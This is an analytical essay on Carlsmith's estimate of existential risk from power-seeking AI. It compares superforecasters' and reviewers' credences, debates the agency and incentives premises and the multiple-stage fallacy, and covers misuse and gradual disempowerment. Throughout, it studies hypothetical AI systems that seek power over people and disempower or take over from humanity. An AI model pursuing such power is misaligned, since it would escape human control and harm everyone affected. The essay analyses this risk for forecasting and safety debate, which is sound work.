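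Garfinkel's credences multiply to 0.4%, which also surprised him, because he would have predicted a couple of per cent. He was open to the idea that splitting the argument into so many steps had pushed his estimate too low. One reader "guffawed" at Thorstad's total and recommended calibration practice. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, since the probabilities of millions of possibilities must add up to 100%, but agreed that some of the reviewers' numbers were ridiculous.

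### The superforecasters

The company Good Judgment works with "superforecasters", people whose past predictions about world events were unusually accurate. With funding from Open Philanthropy, it had 21 of them review Carlsmith's report. They first answered separately, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other, and others joined in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

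In September 2022, the 21 forecasters gave the incentives premise a median probability of 85%, and 13 of them gave it 80% or more. The ten forecasters whom Good Judgment had classed as AI experts had a median of 89.5%, compared with 82% for the other eleven. That difference is small for groups of this size.

Probabilities for the incentives premise ranged from 20% to 100%. The lowest came from a non-expert who also gave only 15% to the timelines premise and 5% to damage above a trillion dollars, which suggests doubt about the argument as a whole. An AI expert who gave 30% is a better example of specific doubt about incentives, having given 70% to timelines and 80% to large-scale damage. Even so, this forecaster's total of 0.2% was due more to the last two premises, with 12% for disempowerment and 20% for catastrophe.

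Two AI experts gave the incentives premise 100%, and both had overall risk estimates of practically zero. One of them also gave 100% to the difficulty of alignment, but only 0.001% to large-scale damage. Another expert gave incentives only 60% and had an overall estimate of 7.7%, one of the highest in the group. Among these forecasters, as among the reviewers, confidence that companies will want agentic AI was a very poor predictor of how worried someone was.

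Some of the spread may again come from differing definitions. One AI expert gave two forecasts for every question, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged each pair for the published spreadsheet. The other forecasters presumably each chose one reading, and they may have chosen different ones.

### Which premises divide Carlsmith from the superforecasters

The final round shows clearly where the disagreement lies. The table gives the superforecasters' medians. The products and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

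| | Carlsmith | September 2022 | May 2023 | Carlsmith ÷ May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
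| Total stated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

The May 2023 superforecasters' median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. On these figures, they thought it about twice as likely as he did that APS systems would be feasible, strongly incentivised and much harder to build safely than unsafely.

The last three premises more than reverse this. The superforecasters' medians for them multiply to 0.5%, while Carlsmith's credences multiply to 25%, about 49 times as high. The disempowerment premise alone accounts for a factor of 8. The superforecasters evidently expected people to contain power-seeking systems, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view.

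The superforecasters' medians for timelines and incentives, the two premises that contain the agency premise, multiply to 72%, compared with Carlsmith's 52%, so citing their 1% as support for doubts about agency misreads it.

One reason to be careful with that 72% is that the same group, in a separate question, gave only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap. For example, a system that beats everyone at hacking and plans its attacks could be an APS system without having general intelligence. Some forecasters may also have read the APS definition loosely, in which case their high figures concern planning systems that Carlsmith would not find especially dangerous.

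The group was less optimistic when asked about a longer period. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the group gave a 6% chance that loss of control would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. He found few of the forecasters' arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on distant questions, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that their disagreement should make him less confident, since their agreement would have made him more confident. He was least inclined to defer on the last premise, because whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Without that premise, the gap between the two products falls from a factor of 25 to about 10.

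### Why the medians do not multiply to the median total

The May 2023 medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median total was 1%. In September 2022 the product was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. The two figures can differ without any arithmetical mistake, because the product is the total for a forecaster who gave the median probability for every premise, and there may be no such forecaster.

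Suppose three forecasters each give 5% to a different one of three premises and 50% to the other two. The median for every premise is 50%, and the medians multiply to 12.5%. But each forecaster's own probabilities multiply to 5% × 50% × 50%, or 1.25%. Each forecaster strongly doubts one premise, and the medians don't reflect that doubt.

The answers from September 2022 are similar. One forecaster's lowest probability was 10%, for the difficulty of alignment. Others gave their lowest to damage (0.001%), disempowerment (1%) or catastrophe (10%).

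Multiplying the medians can also give too low a probability. If three forecasters answer two premises with 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of the medians is 4%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, which have a median of 18%.

Forecasters also stated their totals separately, and some totals do not match the product of their six credences. One AI expert gave a total of 15%, although the six credences multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with credences that multiply to less than 0.01%. Either they thought catastrophe could happen without all six premises, or they did not trust the multiplication. The 1% therefore represents the group's overall belief better than the six medians do, though the medians are more useful for explaining that belief.

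### The 2025 dispute over whether 80% was too low

In 2025, commenting on a LessWrong post about the advantages of working as a "moderate" in AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to hold views that now looked absurd and that "extremists" had criticised at the time. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

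Another commenter replied that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a much stronger condition than somebody trying to build them, and APS systems are a narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction "as to these simple facts".

The correction does not fully justify the 80% estimate, and its author did not claim that it did. A 20% chance is still high for a future in which nearly all the systems that matter lack the APS properties. The commenter gave the premise a probability of about 90% and thought Carlsmith's report was wrong in other important ways.

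Another commenter thought even 90% was far too low and offered a bet that a third party could judge. This person proposed more than $1 billion in annual spending on building such systems as a reasonable definition of strong incentives, and had trouble imagining any definition that companies were not already meeting.

The commenter who defended 90% had meant incentives worth much more than $1 billion when APS systems become feasible. By then, another kind of AI might have turned out surprisingly better, such as one that does the work without planning based on an accurate picture of power over people. Strong incentives for APS systems might also appear only after other systems had automated the whole economy, and the commenter wanted to exclude that case because it is so different from the one Carlsmith had in mind. On reflection, the commenter thought 95% might be closer but still did not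 find 90% crazy.

They agreed about most of the facts. Both expected people to pay enormous sums for a strong APS system, and the defender thought buyers would already pay more than $50 billion for one. The remaining doubt of 5% to 10% is about whether the best product will include strategic awareness. The agents sold since 2024 provide the least evidence on this point. A bet on spending would not have settled it, because a company can spend billions on agents that plan well but never use what they know about power.

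### Hindsight and the comparison with cars

People who judged the premise in 2025 had seen companies race to build agents, which makes it hard to say what a careful person should have believed in 2021. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had thought about these questions before 2020, insisted that the answer had not been obvious. Another replied that people can still learn from a mistake that is obvious only in hindsight, by looking for the habit of thought that produced it.

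Before most of this evidence existed, Kokotajlo had argued that 80% was too low. In a post that grew out of his review, he applies Carlsmith's reasoning to self-propelled vehicles in the early days of the steam engine. A sceptic then could have pointed out that existing engines did not move themselves. They were too heavy and weak to do so, but this might also have been evidence about which machines would matter economically. Carlsmith had made a similar argument about AI systems that did not plan. Kokotajlo thinks it would still have been reasonable to be more than 90% confident in self-propelled vehicles.

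He also defends an intuition that Carlsmith distrusts, that some tasks require certain abilities. Self-driving cars turned out to need route-finding and image recognition. Companies automated warehouses with robots that move around, although a clever sceptic could have predicted a system of conveyor belts. People also want to automate gathering data, learning a model of the world from it, planning how to achieve a goal and carrying out the plan, and a system that does all of that is an agent by definition.

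A commenter answered that Kokotajlo was not taking hindsight bias seriously enough. Cars seem obviously useful to us, the commenter argued, because we have a huge amount of evidence about them, which we cannot simply set aside. Kokotajlo also chose an example he already knew had succeeded. If Carlsmith gives the premise 80%, sceptical arguments as strong as his should fail about 80% of the time, so one case where they failed is not surprising.

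Kokotajlo agreed that the comparison could not show that 80% was too low. He meant it only to show that doubts like Carlsmith's don't always rule out confidence above 90%, and he accepted that he still had to give arguments for being that confident about AI.

The commenter added that much depends on the claim's wording. A prediction in 1950 that computers would have some military use would have been safe but not very interesting. Quantum computers can also do something useful, but they may remain a niche product.

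## How far the risk total falls if the agency doubts succeed

Carlsmith's five credences other than the one for the incentives premise (65%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) multiply to 6.4%, so his power-seeking total is 6.4% times the probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. The table shows how different values of that probability change his total and those of three reviewers, if each person's remaining credences stay the same. The figures for Nate Soares use six quick guesses from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he put the incentives premise at 100%.

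| Incentives premise | Carlsmith | Nanda | Soares | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4% | 18% | 69% | 0.00011% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 14% | 55% | 0.00009% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 9% | 35% | 0.00006% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 14% | 0.00002% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 7% | 0.00001% |

Refuting the premise about incentives could remove nearly all of Carlsmith's 5.1% total, while confirming it with certainty would raise the total only to 6.4%. The same proportions apply to his later estimate of more than 10% if he still gives the premise 80%, so certainty would raise 10% to 12.5%. Carlsmith writes that he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false.

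The asymmetry arises because his credence starts at 80% and has little room to rise. Nanda starts at 50%, so certainty about incentives would double his total from 9% to 18%. Thorstad starts at 20%, so certainty would multiply his total by five, but only to about one in 900,000.

Thorstad's total stays near zero because his main doubts concern other premises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he examines mathematical results meant to show that agents with many different objectives will seek power. He objects that these results assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, so they show at most that designers must use some judgement. He adds that some of the threats in the models have simple technical fixes. If he is right, companies could deploy AI planners throughout the economy and the risk would remain low.

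Soares is at the other extreme. Even if he accepted that there was only a 10% chance of strong incentives, his risk total would be 7%, still above Carlsmith's 5%. He would also be hard to persuade, because he uses "planning" more loosely than Carlsmith does. In his view, an AI system that designs a working molecular machine must focus its thinking on what the machine will do, and that counts as planning towards an objective even if people build the machine from the system's drawings. Many of the tools that sceptics recommend would be planners on this definition.

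### Uncertainty about whether the doubts succeed

A reader who is unsure about the sceptical arguments should not choose between the top and bottom rows of the table. The right figure is an average, weighted by how likely the doubts are to succeed. Suppose, as an illustration, that strong incentives have a 10% chance if the doubts succeed and a 95% chance if they fail. If d is the probability that they succeed, then:

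incentives premise = d × 10% + (1 − d) × 95%

The doubts would succeed only if the systems that matter lacked either real planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith, replying to Soares, calls the most plausible systems of this kind "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. Their planning would be too brittle or too narrow to carry over to an opportunity to gain power. A perfect butler plans and understands the household, so it would not be an example, however obedient.

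With d at 20%, the incentives premise comes to 78% and Carlsmith's total to 5.0%, almost exactly his own figures. Someone who gave the sceptics a 20% chance of being right would therefore put the premise at roughly his 80%. That person would think there is a 20% chance that the total should be 0.6% and an 80% chance that it should be 6.1%.

The agent products sold since 2024 are a reason to lower d. Lowering it from 20% to 3% raises the incentives premise to 92% and the total to 5.9%, but this assumes the products are strong evidence, about eight times as likely to appear if the doubts are wrong as if they are right. Eight may be too high, since the products show much more about planning than about strategic awareness. If the evidence is only twice as likely, d falls to 11% and the total is 5.5%, so people can disagree a great deal about what the products show and still roughly agree on the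 total.

The total falls substantially only if d, the chance that the doubts succeed, is high. It would have to be about 65% to halve Carlsmith's 5.1%, and about 93% to bring the total below 1%. The mere possibility that non-agentic AI will prove competitive doesn't justify either probability.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds Carlsmith's premises into a model in the program Analytica and recommends entering uncertainty as probability distributions instead of single numbers. As long as the premises are independent, this doesn't change the final probability. A reader who wavers between 10% and 95% on a premise gets the same total as one who is sure of the average. But the distribution also shows how far the total could move if somebody settled the question.

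### Counting one doubt twice

The timelines and incentives premises each contain part of the agency premise, so it is easy to count the same doubt twice. Suppose someone comes to see a one-in-four chance that no affordable method will let neural networks hold a goal through long tasks. This doubt is about feasibility, so it belongs under timelines. If Carlsmith's 65% for that premise did not already allow for it, the credence should fall by a quarter to 49%, which reduces his total to 3.9%.

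If the same person also cuts the probability of the incentives premise by a quarter, the total drops to 2.9%. This counts the doubt twice, because the incentives premise only covers futures where APS systems are feasible, and in those futures the networks can hold their goals. The person might even have reason to raise that probability a little, since planners that work well enough to be feasible are more likely to be worth buying.

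Some doubts apply to both feasibility and incentives. For example, planners might be expensive. At a very high price they would not be feasible, and at a moderate price they would be feasible but worse value than tools. A reader can lower both credences for this reason, provided that each reduction covers a different range of prices. To check for double counting, the reader can directly estimate the probability that APS systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them, then compare it with the product of the two credences. Carlsmith's credences multiply to 52%. Someone whose direct estimate is 40% but whose credences multiply to 29% has probably counted a doubt twice.

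In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives some probability to a broader doubt, that it is misguided to think of AI systems as roughly rational agents. He suspects that this way of thinking crept into his report at several points. If it is misguided, the premises on incentives, alignment and power-seeking may all be wrong together. Suppose the chance of this is 10% and none of his credences allows for it. His total should then fall to 4.6%. The 10% comes off only the first of the three credences, because the later ones then apply only to futures in which that way of thinking is sound. Taking 10% off all three would count the same doubt three times and give 3.7%.

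### How the later premises change

The table of totals changes one credence and holds the others fixed. This is fair only if the reason for the change doesn't affect the other premises, and Carlsmith's own figures suggest that it often does. In his three-premise version, which doesn't assume strong incentives, his credence on the difficulty of alignment is 35% instead of 40%, because he expects fewer unsafe systems to look attractive enough to deploy when incentives are weak.

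We can work out what this implies for futures without strong incentives. If 35% is the average over all futures in which APS systems are feasible, and y is the credence where incentives are weak, then:

35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × y

This gives y = 15%, less than half of the 40% that applies when incentives are strong. The finding that y is below 40% is more reliable than the exact figure, for two reasons. Carlsmith used round numbers, and if his average had been 36%, y would be 20%. The three-premise version also yields a slightly lower total than the six-premise one, although it covers more futures and should, if anything, yield a higher one.

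A successful argument for tools could also lower the probabilities of the later premises in futures where incentives count as strong. If tools did nearly everything that agents could do, people might still have strong reasons to use agents for a few tasks, but they would use far fewer agents overall. A trillion dollars of damage would then be less likely, because that premise covers all deployed systems together. If the probability of strong incentives falls to 20%, damage from 65% to 45%, and disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the total is 0.7%, about half of the 1.3% in the table.

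The probability of the disempowerment premise is less certain to fall than that of the damage premise. Carlsmith expects accidents to prompt corrections such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power. If the world has hardly used agents, a dangerous one would have fewer other agents alongside it, but people might be less ready for it because they would have had few small accidents to learn from and would have few well-behaved agents to help with defence.

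Dependence between premises also weakens the asymmetry. Carlsmith explains his 65% for large-scale damage by saying that strong incentives will tempt some people to deploy unsafe systems anyway. If we learn that the incentives are enormous, and not just that they exist, we should raise that 65% too. With incentives at 95%, difficulty of alignment at 45% and damage at 75%, the total is 7.9%, about 50% higher than 5.1%. The total's rise is limited to a quarter only when the evidence bears on the incentives premise alone.

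### The objection to multiplying stages

Soares emphasizes Carlsmith's own worry that long chains of premises mislead. People who want to appear reasonably uncertain about every stage tend to move their credences towards 50%. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two results, and Soares worries that his estimate reflects the method more than the evidence.

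Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He applied the label to Carlsmith's 5% in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, which began the 2025 dispute over the incentives premise. In the standard example, the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and thought Trump very unlikely to get through them all. According to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver probably judged the later stages with the beliefs he held at the start, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the world after seeing Trump win every earlier stage. Even people who know this rule find it hard to change their beliefs enough for an event they are only imagining.

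A trick coin shows how large the error can be. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of six heads in a row is 50%, because if the first flip is heads, the other five must be too. Someone who multiplied six 50% chances together would get about 1.6%.

Soares thinks that, similarly, if the first few premises about AI come true, a common cause probably makes the rest likely too. He expected to make the mistake himself, and predicted that his quick guesses for Carlsmith's six premises would give a lower total than his guesses for the three-premise version. They did, at 69% compared with 77%.

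Soares also points out that the same method can be applied to survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, aligning AI is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Soares does not endorse these numbers. His point is that modest uncertainty about each of many conditions makes the outcome that requires them look unlikely, whether that outcome is survival or catastrophe.

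Carlsmith answers that some events really do need many things to happen, and that the probabilities of those things should then be multiplied. His example is that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in splitting an argument where its parts are truly separate and, if one underlying factor drives several premises, making that factor a premise. He thinks at least three claims about AI are separate: that it will arrive, that aligning it is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. For example, how easy alignment is has no obvious connection to when AI arrives.

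He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

But Carlsmith concedes part of the objection. He had been thinking about raising his probability for disempowerment, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over completely. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to take over.

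Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a related problem in a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In the model, humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that a person with no evidence about the layers should think catastrophe more likely than it first appears, because the layers are related. A world without AI agents could be one such layer. If fierce competition between states removes that layer, it may also weaken testing and regulation.

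*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* agrees with Soares that Carlsmith's structure is biased towards optimism, but favors balancing it with one in which survival needs many conditions, rather than simply switching to that one. It also recommends giving outside evidence, such as market interest rates, the same weight as the model's own estimates, and argues that these rates count against a high risk.

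Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust Carlsmith's total of 5%, but it gives little reason to distrust the incentives stage in particular, because his 80% there lowers the product by only a fifth. If the method has made his total far too low, most of the error must come from the later credences of 40% and 65%.

### Routes that skip the incentives premise

In his review, Eli Lifland objects that the six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as systems that somebody deploys even though doing so looks unattractive. He also compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about how to reach a winning position. For AI, that would be a world in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Asking whether one system will cause a catastrophe makes it easy to forget how many people would have to refrain from deploying a dangerous one.

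How much doubts about agency lower the risk depends partly on how many actors could build an APS system. If 100 companies and governments could build one, and each had only weak reasons to do so and an independent 2% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The incentives premise would be false, but someone would probably still build an APS system.

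Carlsmith replied to Lifland that forecasting the chance of a good future would require covering too much, including misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no one deploys such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith also considers which premises could be false without preventing a catastrophe. Nearly any AI takeover would require that APS systems exist, do enormous damage and disempower people. That leaves the premises about incentives and the difficulty of alignment. He doesn't think futures where either is false account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking.

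This may well be true at his own credences, but such routes matter more as the incentives premise becomes less likely. We can estimate their contribution using the 15% probability that his figures imply for the alignment-difficulty premise when incentives are weak. With the incentives premise at his 80%, futures with weak incentives add 65% × 20% × 15% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 0.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 5.6%. If the incentives premise falls to 10%, these futures add 2.2 points, and the total is 2.8% instead of the 0.6% in the table.

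The estimate of 2.2 points is probably too high, because it keeps Carlsmith's credences for damage and disempowerment, and both may be lower when few people deploy agents. If we halve the contribution of futures with few deployed agents, a sceptic who lowers the premise's probability from 80% to 10% lowers the power-seeking total from 5.4% to 1.7%. That is a fall of about two thirds, whereas the simple product gives a fall of almost nine tenths.

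Some reviewers evidently considered more than the product of their credences when estimating the total risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. He shared the worry about multiplying stages, so he may have corrected for that, counted risk from routes that skip a premise, or done both.

### The whole AI total

A person who wants the whole AI total, and not just the power-seeking total, must also ask how dangerous the future would be without APS systems:

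R = a × r(agents) + (1 − a) × r(no agents)

R is the total risk from AI, and a is the chance that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. r(agents) and r(no agents) are the risks with and without such systems. For Carlsmith, a is 52%. His last four credences multiply to 9.9%, which can serve as r(agents). He gives no figure for r(no agents), so the values in the table are invented.

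| r(no agents) | R if a = 52% | R if a = 26% | R if a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

If futures without agents carry no risk, halving *a* halves the total. If they carry a 2% risk, the total falls from 6.1% to 4.0%, a drop of a third. If they carry a 5% risk, it falls by only a sixth. Doubts about agency lower *R* in proportion to the difference between the risk with agents and the risk without them.

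The 9.9% is too low for the total risk from AI because it leaves out the risk that people could misuse AI in a future with agents. Adding an independent 2% risk for such misuse raises r(agents) to 11.7%. Halving a then lowers R from 7.0% to 4.5%, still a drop of a little over a third.

The reason a is lower also matters. In some futures without APS systems, AI never becomes very capable. In others, it is extremely capable but doesn't plan with an understanding of power, which is surely more dangerous. For simplicity, suppose that AI is less capable in all of the 35% of futures where Carlsmith's timelines premise fails, and that the risk there is 1%. Suppose also that the 13% where only the incentives premise fails have very capable tools and a risk of 5%. R is again 6.1%. If slower progress halves a, R falls to 3.8%. If doubts about agency halve it, the probability shifts to futures with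 very capable tools, and R falls only to 4.9%. An argument that AI will be powerful but not agentic therefore lowers the risk estimate less than an argument that it will not be powerful.

Lifland, one of the few reviewers who gave both kinds of total, put the power-seeking risk at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. The extra five to ten points do not measure r(no agents), because they include routes that skip a premise as well as routes without power-seeking. They do suggest that he thought the six premises covered most of the danger.

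### Misuse and structural failure

In misuse, a person supplies the goals and the plan. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no understanding of power over people. People chose the target, studied it and designed the attack. A tool far better than any human at designing pathogens or finding software flaws could make much worse attacks possible without being any more of an agent than Stuxnet was.

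Carlsmith points out that AI without power-seeking won't resist containment, but this is little reassurance about misuse. A government or terrorist group that misuses a tool adds the tool's abilities to its own, and it will hide what it is doing, protect its access and try again when it fails.

People with only AI tools face limits that people with AI agents would not. They can direct only so many systems at once, and they need accomplices, who may refuse, make mistakes or talk. A ruler who uses surveillance software to try to hold power forever still needs police officers to act on what it finds. Agents that could replace the officers would remove that check. Some of the danger from misuse therefore depends on agency too, though designing a pathogen may take only a few people.

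Structural failures arise from how people and systems interact, without anyone intending harm. For example, two rival nuclear powers might each adopt software to predict whether the other is about to launch. Both programs only return probabilities, and each is more accurate than the officers who use it. Because the warnings come quickly, both governments shorten the time they allow for a decision. A false alarm then leads one side to make preparations, which the other side's program correctly detects, and neither government has left itself enough time to find out what happened.

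No AI system in this example pursues a goal. It is less clear how often such failures would be existential. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild, and people can correct a slower failure once they notice it. Structural failures probably add less to the risk of existential catastrophe than to the risk of disasters that humanity could recover from.

### Does gradual disempowerment need agents?

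In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future more slowly, without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on their participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over the work people do, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

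Each step may make sense for whoever takes it. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have. A government that now gets most of its revenue from AI companies pays more attention to them than to voters, and then passes laws that speed up the replacement. People may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who holds back alone falls behind.

Doubts about agency would also lower the risk from this route. Although it involves no power-seeking AI, it requires AI to replace people on a vast scale, which Karnofsky's tools would not do. If software only makes recommendations, institutions still need people to decide and act, and those people can strike, resign or refuse an order. To make most workers unnecessary, AI would have to carry out whole jobs, including those of managers who respond when a plan fails. That requires agentic planning in the loose sense,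 and some of the jobs would also require an understanding of power.

Drexler's economy of specialised services could contain agents even if narrow systems together did all the work. A fully automated company can count as a planner by Carlsmith's standard, and it is strategically aware if it also models its rivals and regulators well enough. An economy of such companies is full of agents, so its risks belong in the first term of the formula.

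One version of gradual disempowerment needs only AI tools. Suppose a finance ministry uses software to draft its budget. Officials can change anything, but over the years they find that their changes usually make the budget worse, so they stop. New officials never learn to write a budget without the software. People still sign every page, but they no longer know enough to write a different one. This loss of control would be easier to reverse than one in which people had no jobs or income to bargain with, because the officials still hold legal authority and could train successors. It becomes permanent only if nobody uses that authority for a very long time.

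Gradual disempowerment therefore depends on agency more than one might expect of a scenario with no power-seeking AI, so doubts about agents can lower the risk total further. Suppose that half of the illustrative 2% risk without agents came from gradual disempowerment, and that this half turns out to need agents. The risk without agents falls to 1% and the risk with agents rises to 10.9%. The total AI risk is still 6.1%, but halving the chance that agents are built now cuts it to 3.6%, a fall of two fifths instead of a third.
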